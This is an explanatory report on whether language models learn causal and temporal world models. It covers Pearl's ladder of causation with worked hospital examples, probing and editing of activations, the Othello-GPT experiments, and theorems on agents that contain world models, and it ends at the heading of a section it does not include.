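# Do language models build causal and temporal models of the world?

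## What it means to model the world, its causes and its timeline

A large language model is a neural network that learns to produce text by predicting how passages of human writing continue. These models answer questions about geography, medicine, history and much else, but researchers disagree about what they have learned. Some argue that a network can predict text well only if it forms an internal model of the things the text describes. Others argue that it learns which words go together and repeats those associations. A third group expects both machines and people to combine partial models with pattern matching. *LLMs and World Models, Part 1* (Mitchell, 2025) describes a 2022 survey in which language researchers split almost evenly on whether a model trained only on text, given enough data and computing power, could understand language in any non-trivial sense.

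Part of the disagreement is about what words mean. Li, Viégas and Wattenberg (2025), in *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn a "World Model"?*, recall heated arguments in which nobody could tell what the argument was about. Both "world model" and "causal" have several meanings in this field, and an experiment that settles a claim under one meaning may be irrelevant to it under another.

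### Predicting the next token

A language model handles text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given the tokens so far, it computes a probability for every token that might come next. The training procedure compares this forecast with the token that actually follows and adjusts the network's parameters, the millions or billions of numbers that fix how it computes, so that the actual token would have received a higher probability. In symbols, it looks for parameters θ that make the following sum, taken over the whole training text, as small as possible:

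−Σ log p_θ(x_t | x_1, …, x_{t−1})

Here x_t is the token at position t. In *Do Large Language Models learn world models or just surface statistics?*, Li calls this a guessing game that the network plays against itself over and over.

In the passage "She put the ice in the pan and lit the stove. Ten minutes later the pan was full of", the likely next word is "water". A network could predict it by representing ice, heat and the passing of ten minutes, or by learning that "ice", "pan" and "stove" often come shortly before "water". The formula scores only the prediction, so it favours neither route. *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (2026) takes the hopeful but tentative view that prediction over sufficiently diverse data may implicitly teach a network about actions and their effects.

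Developers usually train models further after this stage, for instance on people's ratings of their answers. They train reasoning models to write out intermediate steps before answering. Models still get most of their information about the world from next-token prediction.

Activations are the numbers a network computes inside its layers while processing an input. Each token has its own list of activations at each layer, often several thousand numbers long. The parameters stay fixed once training ends, but the activations change with the input, so "bank" has different activations in a sentence about rivers than in one about loans. A static word embedding, an older method, instead gives each word a single list of numbers, computed from the words it appears with, that stays the same in every sentence. Researchers have to examine the activations to find out whether a language model contains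 a model of the world, and not only whether its output reads as if it did.

### Three meanings of "world model"

In its loosest use, the term "world model" covers stored facts, such as that ice melts at 0 °C or that Lima is in Peru. A network may hold many such facts, all correct, with nothing connecting them.

A stricter use of the term requires the network to represent the current state of the situation. After the first sentence about the pan, such a network has activations that correspond to "ice in the pan, stove lit", and they change as the situation in the story changes.

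The strictest use adds a model of how states change when somebody does something. Suppose she turns the stove off after one minute: how much ice is left? This use comes from reinforcement learning, the branch of AI in which a program learns to act from rewards. Zidan, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *World Models*, a survey of the field, write such a model as

p_θ(s_{t+1}, o_{t+1}, r_t | s_t, a_t)

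which is the probability of the next state, the next observation and the reward, given the present state s_t and an action a_t.

Jacob Andreas of MIT has proposed a similar scale, which Mitchell explains with models of the solar system. A look-up table returns memorised answers to a fixed list of questions. A map shows which planet lies closest to the Sun, but not where Mercury will be tomorrow. An orrery, a mechanical model with moving planets, shows both. But only a simulator that includes gravity can show how the Earth's orbit would change if the Sun were five per cent heavier. The scale ranks models by the questions somebody could answer with them, which is a more useful test than asking whether a network "understands" astronomy.

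Li and colleagues set their own bar at the representation of a state and leave actions for later work. Their definition runs as follows. Let w be the state of the world, α(w) the data that an observer collects from it, and f₁ the part of the network that turns those data into activations. The network contains a world model if there are two simple functions, g and φ, such that

g(f₁(α(w))) = φ(w)

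Their example is a robot vacuum cleaner. The world is a real living room, α is the camera, and φ reduces the room to the robot's position on a floor plan. The equation holds when a simple function g can read that same position from the activations. In practice it will hold only approximately.

The function g must be simple, because almost any activations would qualify if g could be arbitrarily complicated. Li and colleagues add two more conditions to keep the definition from being trivial. The model must be learned, meaning that no equally simple function could have read φ(w) directly from the input data. It must also be emergent, meaning that the network's output does not already contain it. For example, if a network is trained to classify reviews as happy or angry, representations of happiness and anger in its activations are not emergent.

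A world model in the full sense is an internal representation of the states of some part of the world and how they change, which the system uses to predict or act. It need only cover part of the world, and Li and colleagues suspect that researchers can hope for no more than models that operate in particular contexts in a general-purpose system. Whether the system uses the representation is the part of the definition that experiments most often leave open.

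### Causes and the ladder of causation

Two quantities can vary together because one affects the other or because something else affects both. A causal graph is a diagram that distinguishes these cases with an arrow from each variable to those it directly affects. Whether an effect counts as direct depends on which variables the diagram includes, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Models* (2018) points out. For example, if tar deposits are added, the arrow from smoking to cancer may be replaced by one from smoking to tar deposits and another from tar deposits to cancer.

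A structural causal model is a causal graph with a rule for each variable that sets its value from its direct causes and chance. *On Pearl's Hierarchy and the Foundations of Causal Inference* (Bareinboim, Correa et al., 2020) defines it as four items, ⟨U, V, F, P(U)⟩. U is the set of background factors that the model does not explain, V is the set of variables it explains, F is the set of rules, and P(U) is the probability distribution of the background factors.

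An intervention, written do(X = x), sets a variable from outside instead of observing its value. It replaces the rule for X with the constant x and leaves every other rule alone, which removes all the arrows pointing into X. A randomised trial aims to do the same with real patients. A coin flip decides who takes the drug, so a patient's education or insurance no longer influences that. This removes confounding. A confounder is a common cause of two variables that makes them vary together even if neither affects the other.

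The computer scientist Judea Pearl ranked questions about such systems on a "ladder of causation". Pearl (2018), in *Theoretical Impediments to Machine Learning With Seven Sparks from the Causal Revolution*, sets out its three rungs with examples like these:

| Rung | Typical question | Notation |
|---|---|---|
| Association | What does a symptom tell me about a disease? | P(y \| x) |
| Intervention | If I take aspirin, will my headache go? | P(y \| do(x)) |
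| Counterfactual | Was it the aspirin that stopped my headache? | P(y_x \| x′, y′) |

The last expression is the probability that Y would have been y if X had been x, given that X was actually x′ and Y was actually y′. A counterfactual question is about what would have happened in a particular case if something had been different.

### One treatment on all three rungs

In a hypothetical hospital, half the patients with a disease have a severe form and half have a mild one. Doctors give one treatment mostly to the severe cases.

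| | Chance of treatment | Recovery if treated | Recovery if untreated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Severe | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.3 |
| Mild | 0.2 | 0.9 | 0.7 |

The causal graph has three arrows: from severity to treatment, from severity to recovery, and from treatment to recovery. Severity is the confounder.

A clerk who reads only the overall records is on the rung of association. Of the treated patients, 80 per cent are severe cases, so their recovery rate is 0.8 × 0.5 + 0.2 × 0.9 = 0.58. Of the untreated patients, 20 per cent are severe cases, so their rate is 0.2 × 0.3 + 0.8 × 0.7 = 0.62. Treated patients recover less often, and this is a sound basis for a forecast. Someone who learns only that a patient had the treatment should slightly lower their estimate of the patient's chance of recovery.

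A health official deciding whether to treat everyone needs the rung of intervention. Under do(treatment) severity no longer influences who gets treated, so the official must weight the two groups by their share of all patients. The formula, which Pearl gives for a graph of this shape, is

P(recovery | do(treatment)) = Σ_s P(recovery | treatment, s) P(s)

with s running over severe and mild. It gives 0.5 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.7 if everyone gets the treatment, and 0.5 × 0.3 + 0.5 × 0.7 = 0.5 if nobody does. A treatment that looked mildly harmful raises recovery by 20 percentage points.

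The error can also go in the opposite direction. Bareinboim and colleagues describe an invented drug. Patients who take it survive more than twice as often as other patients (0.74 against 0.32), but giving it to everyone would lower survival from 0.40 to 0.25.

The official's calculation depends on the graph, which can't be confirmed from the records alone. The table could contain the same numbers if doctors had given the treatment at random and "severe" described a complication that the treatment often causes. The arrow would then run from treatment to severity, nothing would confound the comparison, and the difference between 0.58 and 0.62 would be the true effect. The same data can therefore support opposite advice, and choosing between the two requires outside knowledge, in this case whether the severity came before the treatment.

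A severe patient who received the treatment and recovered might have recovered without it. Tian and Pearl (2013), in *Probabilities of Causation*, use the term "probability of necessity" for the chance that she would not have. Neither the records nor a trial can determine it exactly. Suppose that 50 of 100 severe patients would recover with treatment and 30 would recover without it. If 30 recover either way, 20 recover only with treatment, and 50 never recover, then 20 of the 50 who recover under treatment needed it, and the probability is 0.4. If instead 50 recover only with treatment, 30 recover only without it because the treatment harms them, and 20 never recover, then all 50 needed it, and the probability is 1. Any hospital record or trial would look the same in both cases.

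Tian and Pearl prove that when there is no confounding, as among the severe patients here, these limits are the best available. With y for recovery, x for treatment and a prime for "not":

max(0, P(y | x) − P(y | x′)) / P(y | x) ≤ PN ≤ min(P(y | x), P(y′ | x′)) / P(y | x)

For severe patients, the left side is 0.2/0.5 = 0.4 and the right side is 0.5/0.5 = 1. If we knew that the treatment never prevents a recovery, the answer would be exactly 0.4. With the complete structural causal model, including the rule for each kind of patient, we could compute the answer directly.

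Bareinboim and colleagues prove that, for almost all structural causal models, information from one rung does not determine the answers on higher rungs. In 2018, Pearl argued from this ordering that a learning machine that only optimises some property of its observed data stays on the rung of association, however much data it has. It is not obvious that this applies to language models. The hospital records contain only observations, but human writing also contains trial results, instructions, post-mortems and statements that one thing causes another, so a network trained on it receives second-hand reports from all three rungs. It might use them to build something like a structural causal model, or it might only retain the sentences.

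### Dates, order, duration and change

In this report, temporal structure means dates, order, duration and change of state. A date places an event on a calendar, as in "the patient took the drug on 3 March". Order is whether one event came before or after another, and it can be known without dates. A doctor may be sure that a rash followed the drug without knowing when either began. Duration is how long something lasts or how much time separates two events. Change of state concerns which facts still hold. If a patient had a fever on Monday but has none on Thursday, it is still true that she had a fever on Monday, but that no longer describes her current condition.

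A language model can be good at one of dating events, ordering them, tracking change or judging duration without being good at the others. It could store dates as facts without understanding their order. To track change, it must represent the current state and be able to update it. Experiments also tend to test one of these abilities at a time. The best-known search for time inside language models looked for the dates of people, artworks and news stories, so it didn't test duration.

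Time and causation are related but distinct. Causes come before their effects, which is why the answer in the hospital example depended on whether severity or treatment came first. But a falling barometer comes before a storm without causing it. A standard structural causal model specifies the order in which its variables take their values, but doesn't represent how much time passes between them. The hospital model, for example, gives the chance of recovery but not whether recovery takes two days or two months.

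### Reading activations

The commonest tool for looking inside a network is the probe, a simple model trained to read a property, such as a city's latitude, from a network's activations. Gurnee and Tegmark (2023), in *Language Models Represent Space and Time*, describe the standard procedure. They run each of n names through a language model and save the activations at the name's last token, layer by layer. For one layer this gives a table A with n rows and as many columns as there are activations per token, between 4,096 and 8,192 in the models of Meta's Llama-2 family that they used. A second table Y holds the true values, for instance latitude and longitude. Ridge regression then finds the weights W that best turn the one into the other:

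Ŵ = argmin_W ‖Y − AW‖² + λ‖W‖² = (AᵀA + λI)⁻¹AᵀY

The first term is the squared error of the predictions. The second penalises large weights, because a probe with thousands of weights could otherwise memorise its training examples, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. The researchers then apply the probe to names that were not in its training data and compute R², the share of variation in a quantity that the predictions account for. An R² of 1 means the predictions are perfect, 0 means they are no better than guessing the mean, and a negative value means they are worse than that.

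A high R² on new names means that a weighted sum can extract the information from the activations. Restricting the probe to weighted sums guards against it computing the information itself instead of reading it from the activations. Mitchell's *LLMs and World Models, Part 2* (2025) gives the example of a network trained on move sequences from the board game Othello. A sufficiently powerful probe could recover the moves from the activations and compute the board position from them, even if the network had never represented a board.

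Even a simple probe can pick up the wrong feature. *Representation in large language models* (2025) describes work by Levinstein and Herrmann on probes meant to detect whether a statement is true. The probes failed on negated sentences, even after training on the positive versions of those sentences and on other negations. They had apparently picked up a feature that correlated with truth in the training examples but not elsewhere.

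According to the same paper, if every attempted probe fails, that is strong but defeasible evidence that the information is absent. In the Othello case, the first weighted-sum probes did poorly at reading squares as black, white or empty, but later ones succeeded almost perfectly once the researchers relabelled the squares "mine", "yours" and "empty". The information had been there in a format nobody had tried. Belinkov makes the related point in *Probing Classifiers* (2021) that a probe is mainly useful to someone who already has an idea of what to look for.

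The most serious limit of probing is that a network can contain information it doesn't use. In *Probing the Probing Paradigm* (2020), Ravichander and colleagues assigned a linguistic property to their sentences at random, so that it was irrelevant to the task the network was learning. Probes still recovered the property from the network with accuracy well above chance. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a recent review, describes such information as "leftover" because earlier processing produced it but later layers never access it. Li and colleagues describe the same possibility algebraically. If the activations are split into two blocks, the first could contain a perfect world model while the rest of the network reads only the second. A probe would then detect the world model even though it had no effect on the output.

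### Changing activations

To find out whether a network uses a representation, researchers change the representation and observe the output. This is an intervention on the network, in the sense of the do-notation. Li and colleagues cite an early case from 2017, a network trained to predict the next character in Amazon reviews. Its developers found a single neuron whose activation tracked whether a review was favourable. The network wrote negative text when they held the neuron at zero and positive text when they held it at one. This showed that the neuron affected the tone of the network's text, which a correlation between the neuron and the tone of the reviews could not have established.

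The neuron affects the mood of the text but does not determine the next character, so it explains only one aspect of the network's behaviour. A change that has no effect is harder to interpret, because current networks can store the same information in several layers, and altering one copy may leave another intact for the network to use. Artificial changes can also produce combinations of activations that no real text would, and the network's response to these may reveal little about how it normally works.

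Interpretability researchers call a representation "causal" when it affects the network's output, whether or not it represents causes. For example, a network could rely heavily on a representation that treated patients recover less often. That representation would pass every test of whether it affects the output, but it would still capture only an association, the lowest rung of the ladder.

### Testing behaviour and building small worlds

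Behavioural tests score a model's answers to questions without examining its internal activations. They are the only method that works on systems whose activations outsiders cannot inspect, and the one closest to what users care about. Their weakness is that a model can use a shortcut, a pattern that gives the right answer without the reasoning the test is meant to measure. Mitchell recalls an image classifier that appeared to recognise malignant skin lesions but had partly learned to recognise rulers, because photographs of malignant lesions more often included one. Another network seemed able to judge whether one sentence implies another, but its accuracy fell sharply when the number of shared words no longer indicated the answer.

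A good test therefore varies something that should make no difference. *Caliper* (Yu and Zhou, 2026), for example, replaces words such as "smoking" and "cancer" with bare symbols and leaves the causal problem intact. If a model stays accurate after changes like this, that is much stronger evidence than a high score alone. It still doesn't show how the model gets its answers, and researchers disagree about whether that matters. Li and colleagues do not infer a world model even from perfect accuracy, because a large enough look-up table could play noughts and crosses perfectly. Others define a world model by behaviour, so any system that predicts correctly in every relevant situation has one, however it works internally.

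Nobody can list everything in a commercial language model's training text, so nobody can be sure that an answer was not simply in it. Some researchers avoid this problem by training small networks in artificial worlds. They write a program that generates the data, for example 20 million sequences of legal Othello moves, and train a network on nothing else. They can then compare the network's activations with the true state of the world at every step, and test the network on situations they withheld from training. They can also study inductive bias, which is the kind of rule a learning system tends to adopt when several rules fit the data. But a board game has a few fixed rules, and its moves completely determine its state. Human writing is incomplete, often mistaken, and covers many subjects at once, so working out the state of a hospital ward from its notes is a much messier problem than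 working out an Othello board from its moves.

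## The case that prediction leads to world models

Some researchers expect next-token prediction to produce a world model as a by-product. Mitchell recounts in *LLMs and World Models, Part 2* that Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, has speculated that language models develop abstract models of the world from language alone. The argument starts from the link between prediction and compression.

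A program that gave probability p to the token that actually came next can store that token in about −log₂ p bits. A token with a forecast probability of 1/2 costs one bit, and one with a probability of 1/1,000 costs about ten. The sum that training minimises is therefore the length of the compressed text, in slightly different units. A full accounting also includes the program:

total length = length of the model + length of the text given the model

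Suppose a text lists the product of every pair of three-digit numbers. A table of the answers needs 810,000 entries, but the rules of long multiplication fit on a page, give the same answers and also work for four-digit numbers. People who think prediction leads to world models expect human writing to be similar. Because ice melts when heated, authors write that a pan of ice left on a hot stove was later full of water. In their view, the shortest way to predict many such sentences is to represent ice and heat and derive the words from them.

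The argument is incomplete because training minimises only prediction error, not the length of the model's description. A network can therefore learn a long list of special rules without penalty if the list fits into its parameters. The conclusion that prediction leads to world models follows only if networks have too little room for such lists or have an inductive bias towards short solutions. Experiments with simulated orbits have tested this premise. Texts also come from writers, so a good predictor has to reproduce the writers' mistakes as well as the facts.

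In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) called the alternative to a world model "surface statistics", a long list of correlations that does not reflect the process behind the data. They tested which of the two a network learns by using a world small enough to check completely.

### Learning Othello from lists of moves

In Othello, two players take turns placing black and white discs on a board of 64 squares, which starts with four discs in the centre. A move is legal only if it traps at least one of the opponent's discs in a horizontal, vertical or diagonal line between the new disc and another of the player's discs. The trapped discs then change colour. A transcript such as "E3, D3, C5" lists only the squares played, so anyone who wants to know which moves are legal next must work out which discs have changed colour.

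Li and colleagues trained Othello-GPT, an eight-layer GPT-type network, to continue such transcripts. Its vocabulary had 60 tokens, one for each playable square. Nothing in the input indicated that there was a board, that the tokens stood for squares, or which squares were neighbours. They trained one version on four-fifths of a set of about 140,000 championship games, holding back the rest for checking, and another on 20 million games of random legal moves. On new games, the version trained on random play ranked an illegal move first 0.01 per cent of the time, compared with 5.17 per cent for the championship version and 93.29 per cent for an untrained network.

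Memorisation can't explain this. The 20 million games contain up to 1.2 billion moves, and the network has about 25 million parameters, far too few to store them. The researchers also trained a version without any game that opened with C5, one of the four possible first moves. This removed a quarter of all possible games, yet the error rate on games the network hadn't been trained on was only 0.02 per cent. Some positions in those games also arise from other openings, but the network receives only sequences of moves.

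### Reading the board and changing it

The researchers next trained probes to classify each square as black, white or empty. The best weighted-sum probe misclassified 20.4 per cent of squares, not much better than the 26.7 per cent on an untrained network. A probe with one extra layer of computation misclassified only 1.7 per cent at the network's best layer.

Mitchell was unimpressed at the time, because a probe of this kind might compute the board itself. The results from the untrained network partly answer this objection. That network's activations still carry some information about the moves, but the more powerful probe also misread about a quarter of the squares there, so it could not work out the board from just any scrambled record of the game. A trained network might still hold a tidier record of the game, from which the probe could work out the board.

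*Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* (Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg, 2023) removed most of this doubt. When the researchers relabelled the squares "mine", "yours" and "empty" for the player to move, a weighted sum of the network's activations identified up to 99.6 per cent of them correctly. The labels matter because the players alternate. If the network stores "mine" in one direction of its activations, that direction means black on one turn and white on the next, so no fixed weighted sum can identify "black" on every turn. Some parts of the network do attend only to every second move. Mitchell found this much more convincing, and reports that she and her collaborators tried to refute it and failed.

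A probe can read the board accurately from a network that doesn't use that information, so both teams edited the network's representation of the board. Li and colleagues ran the network on part of a game, then adjusted the activations in small steps until the probe's output for one disc switched to the other colour. They repeated this at each later layer, because otherwise the network could still use unedited information. Then they compared the network's predictions with the legal moves on the altered board. If that board had N legal moves, they took the network's N most probable moves and counted how many were illegal and how many legal moves were missing.

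| Edit | Errors without the edit | Errors with the edit |
|---|---|---|
| One disc changes colour, position reachable in play | 2.68 | 0.12 |
| One disc changes colour, position unreachable in play | 2.59 | 0.06 |
| One disc changes colour, by adding a single direction | 2.72 | 0.10 |
| One disc erased, by adding a single direction | 2.73 | 0.02 |

The last two rows come from Nanda and colleagues, who replaced the step-by-step adjustment with one addition per layer, x′ = x + αv. Here v is the probe's direction for "mine", "yours" or "empty", and α sets the strength. The second row is the strongest evidence in the table. The network predicted the moves that the rules would allow from positions that no sequence of legal moves can reach, so it could not have memorised how play continues from them.

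Li and colleagues also changed squares one at a time to see which ones a prediction depended on. In the network trained on random games, these were almost exactly the squares that made the move legal. In the network trained on championship games, many other squares mattered too, as one would expect of a network that imitates players trying to win.

The board representation does not account for everything the network does. Nanda and colleagues found that from about the thirtieth move, the correct moves often appear in an earlier layer than the complete board. Simpler cues may be enough late in the game, when most empty squares are legal moves. Editing the board representation at this stage still changed the predictions, reducing the errors from 1.99 to 0.11, which suggests that the network combines several methods.

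Yuan and Søgaard (2025) extended the work in *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis* by training seven language models, including Mistral, LLaMA-2 and Qwen2.5, on Othello. They concluded that all seven also learned the layout of the board. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) takes Othello-GPT as evidence that a network can track a changing situation as well as store fixed facts. The evidence is less complete for models trained on ordinary text. Researchers have read places and dates from these models' activations, but nobody has the full state of the world to compare with what the activations represent.

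### One board model or many local rules

In 2024, students in a research training programme studied how Othello-GPT computes the board. Their interim report, *OthelloGPT learned a bag of heuristics*, describes many independent rules, each tied to a small part of the board. One is roughly: if a player has just played A4, and B4 and C4 are occupied, mark B4, C4 and D4 as the opponent's. The rule ignores who owns the discs on B4 and C4, so it is sometimes wrong, and later layers correct the errors. Other neurons respond mainly to the move number, which helps because corners are almost never legal early in the game.

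The students found the same thing in how the network gets from the board to the legal moves. Othello has 1,036 line patterns that can make a move legal, and individual neurons in three of the later layers detected 75 per cent of them almost perfectly. The students could not rule out that the network had also learned one compact algorithm, but their best guess was that it had not.

Singh, Wen and colleagues (2025), in *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT*, tried to predict each neuron's activation with a short decision tree of at most four yes-or-no questions about the board and the last move. In one of the layers that select moves, the trees reached an R² above 0.7 for 913 of 2,048 neurons. They then switched off the neurons that respond to a particular pattern. For squares away from the centre, the move's probability fell almost to zero in 7.7 per cent of the positions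 where that pattern made it legal, compared with 0.8 per cent of those where a different pattern did. The neurons therefore act as the trees describe, but in most positions something else kept the move's probability up. Singh and colleagues also cite work by Maar on "flip" circuits, which carry changes of ownership from one move to the next and do not fit local rules of this kind.

Mitchell compares such a network to Ptolemy's astronomy, which predicted the planets' positions by adding more and more circular motions. She doubts the network could easily adapt to a ten-by-ten board, as a person who knew the rules could.

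Readers who commented on the students' report questioned whether "bag of heuristics" and "algorithm" are really alternatives. An ordinary program that checks for legal moves also performs a long series of local checks. If it performed them all at once, an observer might see only a mass of unrelated rules. The network also cannot use the obvious method of updating the board after every move, because a game can last 60 moves and the network has eight layers. The finished board for one move exists only in a late layer, where the early layers working on the next move cannot reach it. Combining many approximate rules in parallel may be close to the best such a network can do.

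Chawla, Hall and Lovato (2026), in *MetaOthello*, tested how far the board representation depends on one particular game. They trained networks on pairs of games, such as standard Othello and a variant in which a capture flips only the two outermost trapped discs. A probe trained on one game could edit the network's representation of the board in the other almost as well as that game's own probe. In another pair, the rules were identical but the researchers shuffled the tokens, so each game used a given token for a different square. The two board representations looked unrelated until the researchers rotated one to align with the other, which gave a similarity of 0.98, compared with 0.68 for random data. The network thus represented the board in the same way for both vocabularies, which associations between particular tokens would not explain.

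Both sides of the dispute accept that the activations encode the board and that the network uses this encoding. Othello-GPT therefore has a world model under the definition that requires only a representation of the current state. It is less clear whether the network has anything like the general rule for captures, since much of what researchers have found applies to particular squares. The result is mixed for the compression argument, because the network found something far shorter than its training data but nothing as short as the rules of Othello, which take a paragraph.

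### Agents that cope with changed environments

Experiments like these show that prediction can produce a world model, but not that capable systems must have one. Two theorems from Google DeepMind address whether they must. In *Robust Agents Learn Causal World Models*, Richens and Everitt (2024) consider an agent that makes a decision, such as a diagnosis, based on observations. The environment is a causal graph with a probability for each variable given its direct causes. The agent's regret, δ, is how far its expected score falls short of the best possible.

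The theorem assumes that the agent's decision does not affect the variables that determine the score, which holds for diagnosis and forecasting but not for steering a car. It also assumes that no single policy is best in every version of the environment, since otherwise the agent would not need to adapt. Most importantly, it assumes that the agent keeps its regret below δ after any "local" intervention on any variable, and after any random mixture of such interventions. A local intervention fixes or transforms a variable without reference to the others. The agent may know which intervention has taken place but gets no chance to practise.

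If all this holds, an outsider who knows the scoring rule can reconstruct an approximate causal model from the agent's decisions alone. It covers every variable that influences the score, including ones the agent cannot observe. The reconstructed probabilities P′ satisfy

|P′(v_i | pa_i) − P(v_i | pa_i)| ≤ γ(δ)

where pa_i stands for the values of the direct causes of variable V_i. The error limit γ(δ) is zero for a perfect agent and grows in proportion to δ when δ is small. With δ above zero, the reconstruction may miss weak causal arrows. The result holds for almost all environments, and the exceptions need finely tuned probabilities.

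The proof finds the point at which the agent changes its mind. Imagine a doctor who scores 1 for diagnosing an infection that is present, −1 for diagnosing one that is absent, and 0 for making no diagnosis. She can't see who is infected. Without vaccination 80 per cent of patients catch the infection, and an outsider wants to discover this figure by watching her. He tells her that with probability q nobody on the ward has had the vaccine, and that otherwise all infections have gone. Her expected score for a diagnosis is

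q(0.8 − 0.2) + (1 − q)(−1) = 1.6q − 1

so the best policy is to diagnose only when q exceeds 0.625. The outsider sees the switch at 0.625, and since he knows the scoring rule he can solve for the unknown 0.8. If he repeats the exercise with a fully vaccinated ward and the switch comes at 0.833, the infection rate there is 0.6. The rates differ, so vaccination affects infection. In general the switch comes at

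q = 1 / (1 − Δ₁/Δ₂)

where Δ₁ is the difference in expected score between the two decisions under the intervention of interest, and Δ₂ is the same difference under the comparison intervention, which the scoring rule supplies. Further queries of this kind give the remaining probabilities and arrows. An imperfect agent may switch slightly too early or too late, and this is where the error comes from.

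One can use the reconstructed model to answer every question on the ladder's intervention rung but not, in general, counterfactual questions. Richens and Everitt also prove the converse, that an accurate causal model is enough to find good decisions after such changes.

### Agents that reach many goals

The second theorem, from *General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025), varies the goal and keeps the environment fixed. In the paper's example, a maintenance robot must either repair a machine through a series of steps or find an engineer and report the fault. A goal's depth, n, is the number of steps in its longest sequence of sub-goals. For every goal up to depth n, the agent's probability of success must be at least 1 − δ times the highest achievable probability.

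The environment has finitely many states, and each is reachable from every other. Its probabilities do not change over time, the agent observes its state completely, and at least two actions are available. The agent always responds to the same history and goal with the same action. Under these assumptions its choices determine an estimate P̂ of the probability P that action a in state s leads to state s′, with

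|P̂ − P| ≤ √( 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) )

An agent half as successful as the best possible agent on goals of depth 101 would reveal a probability of 0.5 to within 0.1. For an event with a probability of 0.01, the error could be as large as about 0.02, twice the probability itself. An agent can therefore be competent at long tasks and still model rare events poorly.

The proof again relies on finding where the agent switches its choice. The agent must take action a in state s, say, 100 times, and it may choose between two goals: that at most r of these attempts lead to s′, or that more than r do. The two goals require different first actions, so the first action reveals the choice. As r increases, the first goal becomes easier and the second harder, and the best agent switches from the second to the first near the median number of attempts that lead to s′. This median is about 100P, where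 P is the probability that taking a in s leads to s′. If the agent switches at r = 30, P is about 0.3, so P can be estimated from the agent's actions without examining its internals.

Richens and colleagues tested a version of this method in a random environment with 20 states and five actions. Their agents failed completely at some goals, which violates the theorem's assumption. Even so, as the agents learned to reach deeper goals, the average error of the recovered model shrank at about the rate expected from the theorem.

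The result does not apply to agents that look only one step ahead. Such an agent needs to know only which action is most likely to bring about the immediate outcome. It may know that the left-hand lever works more often than the right without knowing whether it works nine times in ten or one time in ten. Richens and colleagues prove that even a perfect one-step agent's choices place no useful limit on any single probability. The 2024 theorem has no such exception, because it concerns single decisions and its information comes from changes to the environment instead of from long goals.

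*General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extended the 2025 result to partially observed environments and to agents that randomise their choices. For these agents, δ must be below one half, because an agent that tossed a coin between the two goals would always do at least half as well as the best agent, but its choices would carry no information. Cifuentes also showed that competence at a much smaller set of goals is enough.

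The two theorems recover different kinds of knowledge. A model can predict what each action leads to without specifying which of two simultaneous variables causes the other. Coping with changes to the environment requires knowing that too, so Richens and colleagues point out that it takes strictly more knowledge than reaching new goals in a fixed environment.

### How far the theorems reach

Both results assume competence that someone has to establish first. To apply the 2024 theorem to a language model that reads hospital notes, one would have to show that the model still diagnoses well after any change to the patients, the diseases or the tests. A high score on ordinary cases is not enough to show this. Anyone who had shown it would already know most of what a hospital wants to know about the model's reliability.

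"Contain" also has a weak meaning here. Richens and colleagues say they prove that a world model exists in the agent's policy, not that the agent uses it to plan. The policy is the agent's full set of responses, so even a look-up table could contain a world model in this sense. The theorem therefore complements the Othello experiments but does not replace them for researchers who require a representation in the activations.

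The one-step exception does not cover language models, even though their basic training rewards only the prediction of the next token. The exception concerns agents that output only their choice of action. A language model outputs probabilities for the next token, so it contains a model of how text continues almost by definition. The environment it predicts is text, so whether it also models the ice and the stove is a separate question.

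Under the 2024 assumptions, the theorems imply that a system without an adequate causal model must decide badly after at least one change to its environment, however well it does before the change. Richens and Everitt add that training in many environments creates an incentive to learn a causal model but does not guarantee that the data are sufficient to learn one. As with the hospital records, even unlimited observations from a single environment may not reveal which variable causes which.

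## The case that models repeat associations found in text

Sceptics argue that even unlimited observational data can leave it unclear which variable causes which, so a system that only learns to predict such data has no way to find out. When the system answers a causal question correctly, they think it is repeating an answer that someone had already written down.

### Two causal graphs behind one table

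The mathematical basis for this view is the causal hierarchy theorem, which Bareinboim and colleagues proved. For a structural causal model drawn at random, the probability is zero that the facts on one rung of the ladder determine the answer to every question on the next. Between association and intervention there are no exceptions, because for every structural causal model, another one produces exactly the same observations but a different result for at least one intervention.

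Bareinboim and colleagues construct such a pair for a medical treatment. In the records, half the patients get the treatment, and the recovery rate is 1/2 both with and without it. The first causal graph has no arrow between treatment and recovery, and a separate coin flip decides each. Treating everyone would therefore leave the recovery rate at 1/2.

The second graph has an arrow from treatment to recovery, and two hidden traits that affect both. Half the patients have trait A and, independently, half have trait B. Doctors treat the patients who have both traits or neither.

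| Traits | Treated in practice? | Recovers in practice? | Would recover if treated? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | Yes | No | No |
| Only B | No | No | Yes |
| Only A | No | Yes | Yes |
| Both | Yes | Yes | Yes |

The four types of patient are equally common, so the records look the same as before. But treating everyone would raise the recovery rate to 3/4. Only patients with trait B alone would benefit, and the doctors never treat them.

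A network trained on these records does best by giving each combination of treatment and recovery a probability of 1/4, whichever graph is true. More records or a larger network would not change this. The order of events showed which graph was true in the earlier hospital example, but it would not help here because the treatment comes first in both graphs.

Many different causal graphs can fit the same observations. *The Causal Description Gap* (Emadi, 2026) describes systems of n on/off variables, or switches, that are always all on or all off when left alone. One switch follows a coin flip, and each of the others copies another switch. Forcing a switch off also turns off every switch that copies it, directly or through others, so the effect depends on which switch copies which. There are n^(n−1) possible arrangements, so ten switches allow a billion causal graphs that all produce the same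 observations.

As Bareinboim and colleagues stress, the theorem still allows causal inference from observations, but only with assumptions. Ibeling and Icard (2021), in *A Topological Perspective on Causal Inference*, mention one sufficient set: all effects are linear, and the random influences on the variables are independent and do not follow a bell curve. They also show that, in general, nobody can verify such assumptions statistically, so the assumptions must come from outside the data. Emadi proves that if the random influences are independent and every combination of values can occur, someone who has the causal graph and the observations needs almost no further information to work out the effects of interventions.

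### Causal parrots

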